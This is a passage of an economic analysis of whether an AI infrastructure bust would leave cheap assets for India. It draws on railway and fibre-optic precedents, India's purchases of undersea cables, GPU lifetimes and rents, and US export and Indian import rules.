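Railway passengers gained a great deal, but much of the benefit came later. In *Time is money*, Leunig calculates that without trains, the journeys passengers made in England and Wales in 1912 would have cost them an extra 14% of national income in fares and time. The benefit falls to 6% after allowing for the many people who would have stayed at home rather than walk or take a coach. Leunig also credits the railways with about a sixth of the growth in the economy's productivity between 1843 and 1912.

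These gains come from the whole network, including lines that companies built long after the mania, and some of the 1840s railways would surely have been built later without it. The mania brought those railways forward but also led to some duplicated track. A passenger in 1850 benefited much less than one in 1912, because trains became faster and cheap travel for ordinary people took time to develop.

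Later owners also did well when they bought at bust prices. Morgan's reorganised railroads had less debt than the companies they replaced, as did the fibre networks that came out of bankruptcy. Results for suppliers varied. Andrew Carnegie, who made steel rails, never bore the railroads' debts and sold his company in 1901 for about $480 million. Lucent, which had lent to its customers, fared worse.

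Whether users shared the savings depended on how much choice they had. A railway with the only line into a town could keep its charges high even if its owners had bought it cheaply, so governments intervened. An 1844 British law required new lines to run at least one train a day with third-class fares of no more than a penny a mile. In 1887, the US Congress created a commission to regulate railroad rates.

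Fibre prices on long-distance routes between cities fell after the bust without such controls, because several owners had cable to fill. But many customers still lacked a fast line to their homes. In 2010 Odlyzko cited estimates that running fibre to almost every American house and business would cost $200 billion to $400 billion, at least twice what companies had spent on the long-distance networks.

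### When a bust helps later users

These cases suggest that a bust helps later users if the assets last a long time, cost little to run and can be put to new uses, and if competition or regulation stops the owners from keeping the savings.

Leftover infrastructure needs to last until demand catches up with supply. That took about a decade for both British railways and American fibre, so equipment with a five-year life would have worn out before much of it was needed. Railway companies had to replace rails and locomotives, and telecoms companies had to replace the electronics at the ends of their cables, but tunnels, embankments and buried fibre lasted for decades. Much of the original spending had gone into those durable parts, whereas a large share of spending on AI infrastructure goes into chips, which age much faster.

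Low running costs matter because someone who buys an asset for very little must still pay to run it. The railways of the 1840s spent about half their revenue on operations, so a buyer who had paid little for a line could have cut prices substantially and still made money. Dark fibre costs almost nothing to keep in the ground.

Spare capacity alone does not create new uses, which take time to develop. Goswami notes that American factories needed about 30 years after the first electric motors to show much gain in productivity, because owners had to redesign the whole factory floor. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, a June 2026 study of whether AI is in a financial bubble, calls the comparison with past booms "useful but dangerous" because such booms often produce lasting winners and large losses at the same time. A country can benefit from spare capacity while it is cheap if its businesses are ready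 to use it, but the surplus may be gone if preparation starts only after the crash.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that society gained from railways, electricity and telecoms because even monopolistic owners could not capture all the benefits, and warns that generative AI may turn out differently. The histories of railways and home internet connections partly support this concern, since cheap assets helped customers much less where one company controlled the only line serving them.

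Location also matters for a country hoping to benefit from another country's bust. European investors supplied much of the money for America's railroads and shared in the losses, but the track stayed in America, and the people who lived along it gained most. India would instead need American losses to pay for computing that Indians can use. Undersea cables are a more encouraging precedent because they connect several countries, and Indian companies bought some of them cheaply after the telecoms bust.

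## How Indian companies bought undersea cables after the telecom bust

In January 2004 Reliance Infocomm, the Reliance group's telecoms company, paid $211 million for the cable operator FLAG Telecom. In mid-2005 Videsh Sanchar Nigam Limited (VSNL), a former state monopoly by then part of the Tata group, paid $130 million for the Tyco Global Network. Each network had enough cable to circle the Earth. These purchases are the closest Indian precedent for what the Mint column proposes, and they succeeded only in part.

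### Reliance and FLAG

FLAG, short for Fiber Optic Link Around the Globe, opened its main cable in 1997. The cable ran about 28,000 km from Western Europe to Japan and came ashore in Mumbai. FLAG later added a 14,500 km loop connecting New York, London and Paris, and another connecting Hong Kong, Seoul, Tokyo and Taipei. According to Rediff, the whole network was around 50,000 km long, and the company's shares were worth $7 billion at their peak.

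In April 2002 banks demanded early repayment of loans for the Atlantic cable, and FLAG filed for bankruptcy. siliconindia's *Reliance acquires FLAG for $207 million* (2003) put FLAG's debts at more than $4 billion. Under the plan described in Blackstone's *Flag Telecom Files Plan of Reorganization*, the old shareholders received nothing. The cables kept working throughout, and FLAG left bankruptcy in October 2002 with more than 130 customers, as Lightwave's *Flag Telecom emerges from Chapter 11 with network intact* reported.

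By the time Reliance bought FLAG, the company had already shed its worst debts. Its largest shareholder, with 37.1%, was a fund specialising in distressed investments. The $207 million often given as the price was Reliance's first offer, made in October 2003. It was more than 50% above FLAG's market value of about $136 million.

Business Standard's *Reliance buys Flag for Rs 950 crore* reports that the private equity firm Pivotal then bid $220 million, and Reliance raised its offer to $211 million. An unnamed bidder offered $240 million, but FLAG's board decided not to pursue it. Reliance had already secured the votes of two investors with 45.7% of the shares, and shareholders approved its offer on January 13. FLAG announced that day that the deal was complete, although Business Standard reported that Reliance still needed the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to approve the transfer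 of FLAG's American licences.

The price was about 5% of FLAG's debts at bankruptcy and 3% of its peak market value. Neither figure is what the cables cost to build, so the true discount is uncertain. Reliance paid roughly one year of FLAG's revenue, which was about $200 million. That is cheap for a global network, but much less of a bargain than a comparison with the boom years suggests.

Reliance also had an immediate use for the cables. It had laid more than 60,000 km of fibre reaching over 600 Indian cities and towns, according to IT World Canada, but Dataquest's *A Jolly Good Bargain* noted that it carried only voice calls abroad and ranked last in that market. FLAG would let it carry data as well.

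### The landing station in Mumbai

An undersea cable connects to a country's networks at a landing station on the coast. VSNL owned the station in Mumbai where FLAG's cable came ashore and competed with the companies that wanted to use the cable. Eight days before Reliance's takeover, FLAG complained to the US government that VSNL was keeping bandwidth into India scarce. The complaint, FLAG Telecom's *USTR Section 1377 Request for Comments Concerning Compliance with Telecommunications Trade Agreements* (2004), called India "effectively undersupplied" while owners elsewhere could not fill their cables.

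India ended VSNL's monopoly on international services in 2002, and a minister confirmed FLAG's right to sell capacity to other Indian operators. FLAG then spent almost a year negotiating access to the station. The agreement covered 15 circuits of 155 megabits per second each, about 12% of the cable's original capacity into and out of India. By FLAG's account, VSNL connected only nine. VSNL wanted FLAG to favour its business partners and promise not to sell more circuits to its domestic competitors.

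VSNL charged $300,000 per circuit for access to the station. Fifteen circuits would have brought in $4.5 million, while FLAG estimated that comparable stations in Spain, Italy and Malaysia had cost an average of about $700,000. Connecting a circuit to an Indian network cost another $300,000, plus about $49,000 a year, for what FLAG described as a cable between two rooms in the same building.

FLAG also offered to pay for new equipment that would raise the cable's capacity from 10 to at least 80 gigabits per second. All eight station operators west of India cooperated, but VSNL refused. FLAG had an incentive to portray VSNL unfavorably, and the complaint doesn't include VSNL's reply. Even so, the dispute shows how one station operator could keep a worldwide surplus of capacity from reaching Indian customers.

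### VSNL and the Tyco Global Network

Tyco International was a conglomerate whose products included fire-protection equipment, medical supplies and electronic parts. During the boom, it sold shares in its undersea cable business, TyCom, which investors valued at more than $18 billion, according to The Royal Gazette. Tyco planned 250,000 km of cable linking six continents, but the network it eventually sold had about 60,000 km, across North America, Europe and Asia.

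Demand disappeared soon after Tyco had built its undersea network. In October 2002 the company recorded about $2.2 billion of charges on its undersea business and said it expected no new sales of capacity in the coming year (Tyco 2002). A year later it announced that it would sell the network, which had made an operating loss of $117 million, and wrote down its value by a further $664 million (Tyco 2003).

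No creditor forced Tyco to sell. It had $4.2 billion in cash, but its chief executive, Ed Breen, said the company was not prepared to invest further in the industry. Even a solvent owner may therefore sell very cheaply if the asset is a sideline that loses money every year. Computing, however, is not a sideline for the hyperscalers.

VSNL agreed to buy Tyco's undersea cable network in November 2004, outbidding Reliance. In Le Maistre's *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network*, Alan Mauldin of the research firm TeleGeography estimated that Tyco had spent about $3 billion building the network. Business Standard's *VSNL acquires Tyco for $130 million* quotes a Tata executive, Kishor Chaukar, who put its assets at almost $2.5 billion. By these figures, VSNL's $130 million was 4–5% of the original cost, although it also took on certain liabilities.

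| | FLAG Telecom | Tyco Global Network |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Reliance Infocomm | VSNL |
| Seller | shareholders after a bankruptcy | solvent conglomerate |
| Length of cable | about 50,000 km | about 60,000 km |
| Price | $211 million | $130 million |
| Price per km | about $4,200 | about $2,200 |
| Source of cash | retained profits | retained profits and sales of satellite holdings |

Both discounts were steeper than average. In August 2004 a spokesman for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said about $30 billion of American-owned international telecoms infrastructure had sold for around $4 billion, according to Network Computing's *India's Tata Group Acquires Tyco Network At Bargain Price*. That is an average of about 13 cents on the dollar.

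The American approvals took nearly six months. Converge Digest reported that the FCC approved the sale after reviews by the Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, the FBI, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases for security risks. In April 2005 CFIUS found no threat to national security, Haley reported in *Tyco's Sale to Indian Carrier Passes Muster* (2005). The Indian government had owned 26% of VSNL at the time of FLAG's complaint, so even a buyer with close ties to a foreign state could win approval.

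Tyco's network did not reach India. On a mailing list for network engineers, one member objected that Tyco had no cables in the Indian Ocean. Ramasubramanian (2004), in *VSNL buys Tyco submarine cable network for $130m*, replied that VSNL was opening offices around the world and could use whatever cables Tyco had laid.

VSNL was already building part of the missing connection. A year before the purchase, it had hired Tyco Telecommunications (2003), the part of Tyco that built cables for other companies, to build a new cable of more than 3,100 km from Chennai to Singapore. With later upgrades, the cable could carry 5.12 terabits per second, 64 times as much as FLAG had hoped to get from its cable through Mumbai. VSNL still had to pay for new cable to bring more capacity to India, even though it could buy a long-distance network second-hand.

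### What became of the buyers

When VSNL bought the network, Mauldin warned that paying "cents in the dollar" did not guarantee a profit. Undersea networks are expensive to maintain, and the surplus that made the cables cheap had also lowered the price VSNL could charge for using them. Tyco's operating loss in 2003 was almost as large as the price VSNL paid. Even if some of that loss was depreciation, VSNL needed more traffic.

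Weeks after completing the Tyco purchase, VSNL offered $178 million for Teleglobe, a Canadian company that carried international calls for more than 1,400 wholesale customers. VSNL changed its name to Tata Communications in 2008 and still runs a large international network.

Reliance's telecoms business, later called Reliance Communications, also kept expanding. ABC News' *Fujitsu Wins Cable Contract* reported a $1.5 billion order for new FLAG cables, about seven times what Reliance had paid for all of FLAG. Reliance Communications eventually entered insolvency, and its cable business sought bankruptcy protection in 2019.

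Reliance Communications' failure does not by itself show that VSNL made the better purchase, because fierce price competition in Reliance's heavily indebted Indian mobile business did much to ruin the company. Still, buying FLAG cheaply did not protect Reliance from the consequences of later borrowing. Customers could keep using the cables through two bankruptcies, but investors lost money both times.

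### Cheap bandwidth and India's outsourcing industry

In the outsourcing boom of the 2000s, Indian companies needed international connections to write software, answer customers' calls and process paperwork for clients abroad. Rediff's *VSNL completes Tyco acquisition* (2005) said the purchase would give VSNL more bandwidth to serve such businesses. Network Computing noted that many telecoms experts saw irony in these sales, because American shareholders had paid for infrastructure that would help move American jobs abroad.

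The purchases came too late to have created India's IT services industry. The Quint's opinion article *To Win in the Kingdom of AI* dates the industry's rise to the 1990s and credits a large supply of young engineers, wages far below those in Europe and America, and new telecoms links, including satellites. At that time VSNL still had its monopoly, and the companies that built the surplus of fibre had not yet gone bankrupt.

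The telecoms bust made long-distance capacity cheaper for many countries, so cheap bandwidth also doesn't explain why so much of the work went to India. Few other countries could offer as many English-speaking graduates at Indian wages, and better connections probably helped India make more of this existing advantage.

The landing charges in FLAG's complaint were small compared with the thousands of dollars a year that a client could save by employing an Indian call-centre worker instead of an American one. VSNL's two one-off charges for a 155-megabit circuit came to $600,000. Such a circuit can carry about 2,000 ordinary phone calls at once, so these charges came to roughly $300 per line, and the yearly charge to about $25 per line. Companies also had to pay for capacity on the cable itself.

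Availability may have mattered more than price. A call centre cannot open if no operator will connect its circuit, and it risks losing clients if its only cable breaks. FLAG said that many carriers wanted capacity on two cables so one could back up the other, but that VSNL's restrictions prevented this. Ending the monopoly and building new cables probably helped Indian exporters as much as the change in who owned FLAG and Tyco's network, because Indian companies could rent capacity on a foreign-owned cable.

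### What made the purchases possible

Reliance and VSNL both had money when other telecoms companies did not. VSNL held 16 billion rupees in cash, nearly three times the price of Tyco's network, and expected another 7.8 billion from selling its stake in the satellite company Intelsat. VSNL could therefore bid without borrowing from lenders who had just lost billions in the industry.

Both companies also had customers in India to connect, which gave the cables a value that a purely financial buyer could not count on. According to Chaukar, the unused capacity of Tyco's fibre was ten times the capacity in use, so VSNL could add traffic for years before needing to lay more cable on those routes.

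Reliance and VSNL could use the cables and landing stations where they were, without shipping equipment to India or finding electricity for it there. VSNL did need new cable to reach its purchase, and American regulators had to accept foreign ownership. An Indian buyer of AI equipment would face different obstacles, depending on whether it moved the machines or used them remotely.

Neither buyer had to hurry. Reliance took over FLAG almost four years after the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, and VSNL completed its purchase more than five years after the peak. FLAG's cable to India was still worth upgrading after six years in service.

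## Which parts of AI infrastructure would stay useful

In June 2026, Mint's opinion article *Investors beware* (2026) asked whether AI would leave lasting assets, as the railway and dot-com booms had. A data centre's building can last 40 years, but the servers inside it last about five, and companies spend more on the servers than on the building.

### What the money buys

Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, according to edgar.tools (2026), which reproduces part of the company's annual report. The rest is data-centre land, buildings and related assets. Meta had a similar split at the end of 2025, with $98.0 billion of servers and network equipment and $55.6 billion of buildings, though some of those buildings are presumably offices.

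| Asset | Expected life | Use to a later owner |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, other servers and network equipment | 5–6 years | can run AI models, and can be moved |
| Cooling and electrical machinery | 10–13 years | mostly useful on the same site |
| Buildings | up to 40 years | can house newer chips or ordinary computing |
| Power plants and long-distance power lines | 40–50 years | can supply other customers |
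| Local power lines and substations | decades | little, unless another large customer takes the site |
| Buried fibre | decades | can carry any kind of data |

The first three lifetimes come from Amazon (2026), whose "heavy equipment" is the closest category to cooling and electrical machinery. The 40–50-year lifetime for power is Kshirsagar's figure for American plants and lines built in the 1920s and 1930s.

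Suppose a data centre costs 100, split between servers and everything else in the same proportions as Alphabet's spending, and each part loses value evenly over its life. After five years, the servers would be worth about 5 and the rest about 35. After ten years, about as long as British railways and American fibre took to fill, the servers would be worth nothing and the rest about 30. The data centre would have lost roughly 70% of its original value, even if the building had been well maintained.

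Buyers would do much better if the sale came soon after a bust, because so much of the equipment is new. Amazon's servers and networking equipment had cost $113 billion by the end of 2024 and $172 billion a year later, so at least a third of the stock was less than a year old. Nvidia's sales have doubled since. A buyer in 2027 could use such machines for several years, but if lenders put off selling until 2030, the machines would have little useful life left.

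### Buildings and power supply

A data centre that loses its AI tenants can take on less demanding work, such as storing files or running websites, but it may not suit the next generation of AI chips. Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that new chips are not drop-in replacements and may need new buildings, power and cooling. Converting an older air-cooled hall to hold liquid-cooled racks would be expensive. Sites built in 2026 should be easier to reuse, since their owners designed them for dense racks.

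A warehouse-sized data center far from any city has few uses except computing. In *Ricardo Semler on the prisoner's dilemma on data centers*, Semler (2026) warns American towns of a "Silicon Belt" of stranded assets and broken tax promises.

American utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030, much of it to meet demand from data centres. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, interviewed for *When it all comes crashing down* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, expects that much of the local equipment would be unnecessary if many data centres closed. New power plants could serve other customers where there is demand, and long-distance lines would be useful in most circumstances. Peskoe expects some utilities to ask regulators to spread the cost of the surplus across all customers. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for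 large electricity users, and some state regulators are working on exit fees for data centres that close early. Such fees would give a struggling owner another reason to keep its machines running, even if it could only charge low prices.

Of these assets, a site with a working grid connection would probably sell fastest. Slow power connections are delaying American projects, so a hyperscaler with chips to install might want the site even if it had no use for the chips already there. An Indian company could benefit from these durable American assets only by renting machines there.

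### How long a GPU lasts

Companies disagree about how long a server lasts, and this has led to an argument about whether their accounting is honest. A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. In Rajgopal's example, a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its owner assumes a four-year life, but $5,000 if the owner assumes eight. The longer estimate raises reported profits "though nothing real has changed".

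*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) describes how the useful lives companies assign to servers rose from three or four years to five or six. In early 2025, two of the largest owners changed their estimates in opposite directions. Meta (2025) lengthened the life of some of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years and expected this to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon shortened the life of some of its equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster, which added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon also took charges of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early.

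Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before 2008, thinks the longer useful lives are a fraud. He estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, because accounting rules define useful life as how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same machine. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should also subtract the expected resale price before spreading the cost over those years.

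That definition matters more to an Indian buyer than Burry's accusation. A server that Amazon retires after five years may still suit a university or a small company, so the accounts may understate how long it stays useful to somebody. It is also hard to tell from the accounts how long GPUs in particular last, because the published useful lives cover ordinary servers as well, and American rules do not require companies to depreciate each component separately.

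Kshirsagar's estimate for AI chips is far shorter, at one to three years. He says newer chips overtake them and heavy use wears them out. Wear is a real problem, but a large majority of GPUs would get through three years without trouble. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs in 2024, faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That rate equals about nine such faults a year for every 100 GPUs, and many faulty GPUs go back to work after a restart or repair.

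The A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, is better evidence that the machines survive. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 study, found that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer from the providers it tracked, up from 74% in March. Rents rose 20% over the same six months, even though the number on offer also grew. Plenty of six-year-old GPUs therefore still work, and customers still pay for them, but the figures don't show how many A100s have failed because broken chips aren't listed.

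### What old GPUs earn

The used-chip market is young. Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for second-hand H100s and A100s in July (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026), and Rajgopal still called trading thin at the end of November. Rents are easier to observe. The September rents below are Ornn's, as reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), and the November rents are from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

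| GPU | Rent per hour, September 7 | Rent per hour, November 28 | Change in the week to November 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (released in 2022) | $3.28 | $2.95 | up 2.1% |
| H200 (successor to the H100) | $4.56 | $6.88 | up 14.7% |
| B200 (next generation) | $6.75 | $9.52 | up 4.7% |
| B300 (improved B200) | – | $10.85 | down 5.7% |

Rents were mostly rising three weeks after the November 5 sell-off, so the fall in share prices had not produced a surplus of compute. The two columns may measure slightly different things. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

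H100 rents recovered after falling up to October 2025, a decline that had seemed to confirm that GPUs lose value quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that rents had risen 40%, and attributed the rise to rapidly growing use of Anthropic's models and of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and to new funding for AI companies. Customers who could not get the newest chips took older ones.

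A chip's age affects its rental price even in a shortage. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compared advertised prices in October 2024 and November 2026. The median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024, but only from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, and it fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. These comparisons are rough because the listings change from month to month, but they suggest that even very strong demand does not keep prices up for the oldest chips.

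Ornn is more optimistic about the A100. It estimates that a customer signing a five-year contract would pay 80% of the one-month price, although the A100 would be more than eleven years old by the end. It estimates 60% for the H100 and 54% for the B200, whose current rents include a larger premium for scarcity. Ornn's analysts produce these estimates, and nobody has to trade at them. The company also runs a market in computing, so it gains if investors believe GPUs hold their value.

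All this evidence comes from a shortage, however, and the column's argument depends on a surplus.

### When a free chip is not worth running

A free chip still has running costs, so it is worth using only if

running cost of the old chip ÷ its output < (capital cost + running cost of a new chip) ÷ its output

AI companies measure output in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Ornn calculated that renting an H100 running at full capacity to run Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, cost $0.26 per million output tokens, while a B200 cost $0.16. At Ornn's early-September rents, those costs imply that an H100 produces about 12.6 million tokens an hour and a B200 about 42.2 million.

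The rest of the calculation uses round assumptions. An H100 draws 1.3 kilowatts and a B200 draws 1.8, including each chip's share of the server's power, and cooling adds 40%. Electricity costs 9 US cents per kilowatt-hour, or 8 to 9 rupees, a plausible price for a large Indian user. Space, maintenance and staff cost $100 a month for each kilowatt of server power. A new B200 costs $60,000, including its share of the server and network, which the buyer wants to recover over five years with a 9% return.

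| Cost per hour | Free H100 | B200 bought for $60,000 | B200 bought for $18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $0 | $1.76 | $0.53 |
| Electricity | $0.16 | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| Space, maintenance and staff | $0.18 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total | $0.34 | $2.24 | $1.01 |
| Output per hour (million tokens) | 12.6 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Cost per million tokens | 2.7 cents | 5.3 cents | 2.4 cents |

A free H100 is worth having if the alternative is a B200 at full price. A buyer could pay roughly $7,000 for an H100 with three years of life left and still match the B200's cost per token.

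The last column assumes a bust in which distressed sales cut the price of a B200 by 70%. Its tokens would then cost less than those from an H100 that cost nothing. The H100 loses its advantage once the price of a B200 falls below about $23,000. A severe glut would therefore make the older chips nearly worthless, and the bargains would be in the newest equipment. Nvidia is already shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after the B200, so the B200 could be the old chip by the time a bust comes.

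An electricity shortage in India would be a more serious problem than the electricity price. At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, tokens from the free H100 would still be cheaper than those from the full-price B200, at 4.0 cents per million against 5.9 cents. But the B200 produces 2.4 times as many tokens per kilowatt-hour, so an Indian data centre with a fixed grid connection would give up more than half its possible output by using only H100s.

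Old chips are more competitive when they are used intermittently. If both machines are busy only half the time, the free H100 and the $18,000 B200 cost about the same per token, because the B200's purchase price is spread over fewer tokens. A hospital that analyses scans during the day, or a university whose students need a machine to learn on, might reasonably choose the H100.

By the same calculation, H100 rents could fall 77% from their November 28 price, to about $0.67 an hour, where the cost of tokens would match that of a full-price B200. After running costs, an H100 in constant use would then earn its owner about $2,900 a year instead of about $22,900. The resale value of a working H100 could therefore vary eightfold, depending on whether compute was scarce.

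### Kshirsagar's case against cheap leftovers

Kshirsagar expects that any surplus of GPUs would do little to help newcomers. He argues that if a bust came in 2027, a data centre full of two-year-old H100s would be "comparatively worthless", and only companies with the cash flow of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta could keep replacing their chips. Better software could leave more old machines idle by letting models run on less hardware.

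His prediction depends partly on what the chips are for. He is asking whether a newcomer could use them to challenge the largest AI companies, and three-year-old GPUs would be a poor basis for that. But an Indian company that wants to transcribe Tamil phone calls only needs machines that run an adequate model cheaply, and an H100 can do that as long as B200s remain expensive.

His other argument would hold even if the chips lasted for decades. Railways charged by weight and distance, and regulators eventually limited their rates. Railways could not easily see which farms were most profitable, and they rarely went into farming. Most of the gain from cheap transport therefore went to farmers. AI companies charge by the token, no regulator limits their prices, and they can see which products are succeeding from their records of what customers send them. Microsoft and Google also sell software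 that competes with their customers' products. Kshirsagar calls the result "renting cognition", because the supplier's model does the reasoning that the customer's own program used to do.

If he is right, the owners might earn enough to justify their spending. If they did, there would be no bust, and India would pay full price for a very good service.

Open-weight models are the best answer to this, as Kshirsagar accepts. A company that runs one on a rented GPU pays by the hour, keeps its product to itself and can change supplier. Ornn cites counts of 18 to 22 providers each for several popular open-weight models, and the most expensive provider charges between 1.8 and 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. At several of the ability levels Ornn tested, the cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Closed models were cheaper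 at some other levels, and the best of them had no open equivalent.

The models may be the most durable thing the boom leaves behind. A downloaded model does not wear out, so one that can translate a legal document in 2027 will still be able to do it in 2035. Copying it costs almost nothing. However, it will fall behind newer models, and a collapse in funding could stop companies from giving new ones away.

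Open-weight models alone cannot keep hardware cheap, because a few dominant owners could raise the hourly rent. Ornn is also optimistic about old GPUs only if operators are free to choose where they run a model. Nvidia, the largest seller of new chips, profits when customers replace their old ones. In September 2026 it bought Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The purchase gives Nvidia some influence over the software that keeps old chips useful, though it does not stop anyone from using older chips such as the A100.

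### AI on users' own machines

Other writers expect data centres to empty because customers will run AI on their own computers. In the 1960s, companies rented time on large central computers, and many people expected computing to become a utility like electricity, but businesses bought their own machines instead. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) forecasts the same end for rented AI, with data centres under-used because a computer on the user's desk can do most of the work. Hindustan Times' *Today’s AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026) makes a similar argument for Indian readers, that customers have less reason to keep renting AI as it becomes cheap enough to own and run. Training a model takes enormous computing resources, but users don't have to repeat that work to run it.

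The technical part of the claim is sound. Novaknown puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. It also reports that a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory runs OpenAI's largest open model at up to 79 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

The economic part is weaker. A laptop producing 79 tokens a second makes about 284,000 an hour. OpenAI's largest open model is apparently gpt-oss-120b, which Ornn also tested. Ornn's figures imply that an H100 running it produces about 12 million tokens an hour, more than 40 times the laptop's output. At the $6,699 price Novaknown gives, and with the same five years and 9% return, the laptop's tokens would cost about 69 cents per million if it ran day and night, and more than $16 per million if it ran for an hour a day. Renting a fully busy H100 for the same model cost 27 cents per million.

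Data centres are cheaper because many customers share each chip and keep it busy. The comparison changes for anyone who must keep data on the premises, and for people who already own a suitable computer, since they pay only for the extra electricity. Few Indians own one. The laptop costs roughly twice India's annual output per person, and most go online with a phone that could run only a much smaller model. Long jobs in which many AI agents work together also suit a data centre better than a laptop.

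Local AI could help cause the surplus the column describes by taking customers away from data centres, but it would also make the leftover equipment less valuable, because fewer people would need it. An Indian planner who believed Novaknown's forecast should spend less effort on acquiring GPUs and more on adapting open-weight models to Indian languages and cheap devices.

Users may get cheaper AI without a bust. Hindustan Times' *How the AI Boom Ends* (2026) predicts that demand will hold up while prices fall "by factors of 10". According to Ornn's figures, even during a shortage, a customer running Llama 2 70B paid about 40% less per token on a B200 than on an older H100, although the B200 cost twice as much to rent. If chips keep improving at roughly that pace, an Indian user could save as much by waiting a few years for a newer chip as by buying an old one in a distressed sale.

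## What India could reach and what a bust would cost it

An Indian company could use surplus compute by renting machines abroad, importing used ones, or taking over a failed data centre in India. India could also attract data centres that companies would otherwise have built elsewhere. People often confuse these with cheap leftovers, but they would be new projects at full price.

### Renting machines abroad

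Renting requires the least preparation, and US law does little to prevent it. On November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide significant computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. An Indian-owned company can still rent freely, but the rule would still apply to the Indian subsidiary of a Chinese phone maker because its parent is in China.

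India's data rules keep some computing work in the country. Since 2018 the central bank has required companies to store payment data only in India. They may process it abroad but must delete the foreign copy within a day. The looser Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send most personal data abroad unless the government restricts the destination. A studio could therefore dub films on GPUs in Texas, but a payments company would find it simpler to run fraud checks in Mumbai.

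The distance to American data centres rules out few uses for India. Virginia is about 13,000 km from Mumbai, and light travels through glass at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal needs at least 130 milliseconds for the round trip. Cables take longer routes, and the round trip typically takes 200 milliseconds or more. This delay doesn't affect training a model and barely affects a written answer, but it adds a noticeable pause to a spoken conversation.

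Indian customers would also pay in dollars. If a bust caused the rupee to lose 10% of its value, the same dollar rent would cost them 11% more in rupees. That would be a minor loss if dollar rents had fallen by half.

### Importing used machines

US export rules apply to used chips as well as new ones. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. It also restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries that the US considers riskier. India is not one of the five countries and has not been in any of those groups since 2011, so an American owner can apparently ship GPUs to most Indian buyers without a licence.

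Under guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May, Chinese-owned buyers need an export licence wherever they are. This could help India in a distressed sale by keeping out some of the bidders with the strongest reasons to pay a high price.

These rules have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Holland & Knight (2026) describe as a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips. Vajiram & Ravi's *US AI Export Rule Excludes India from Benefits of Closest Allies* explains that the rule put India in a middle tier with limits on imports. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until the November 2026 rule.

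A leaked draft of another rule would have sorted chip purchases worldwide by size. Fudan University says the least restrictive tier would have covered orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs or their equivalent, and expects that even those buyers would have faced strict conditions. Under such a rule, an Indian university could probably still have bought a few hundred used chips, but anyone trying to buy up GPUs the way Reliance bought FLAG would have needed the US government's consent.

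India's own import policy is a more immediate obstacle. Under the foreign trade policy of 2023, companies need government authorisation to import used computers and many other used electronic goods. Such controls help keep out electronic waste, but they also cover a two-year-old server that cost half a million dollars. The Indian government could remove this barrier on its own.

The importer then needs a suitable building and a grid connection. Ten thousand B200s would draw about 25 megawatts (MW) including cooling, based on the power figures used earlier. A buyer who has to wait for either the building or the connection could lose a year or more of the chips' useful life.

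### What India has built and what it has announced

India had about 1,575 MW of data-centre capacity in 2026, up from 375 MW in 2020, according to government figures cited by EconoTimes. The rating agency Crisil expects colocation capacity, which owners rent out to other companies, to reach about 7,500 MW by March 2030. Announced plans are much larger. *India's Data Center Boom Should Learn from its Dams* (Saklani and Kapoor, 2026) puts cumulative investment commitments at more than $126 billion by the end of 2025 and cites a projection of more than $180 billion in 2026.

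| Project or total | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All Indian data centres | about 1,575 MW | operating |
| Nxtra, the data-centre business of Bharti Airtel | 300 MW, rising to 1,000 MW | expansion planned |
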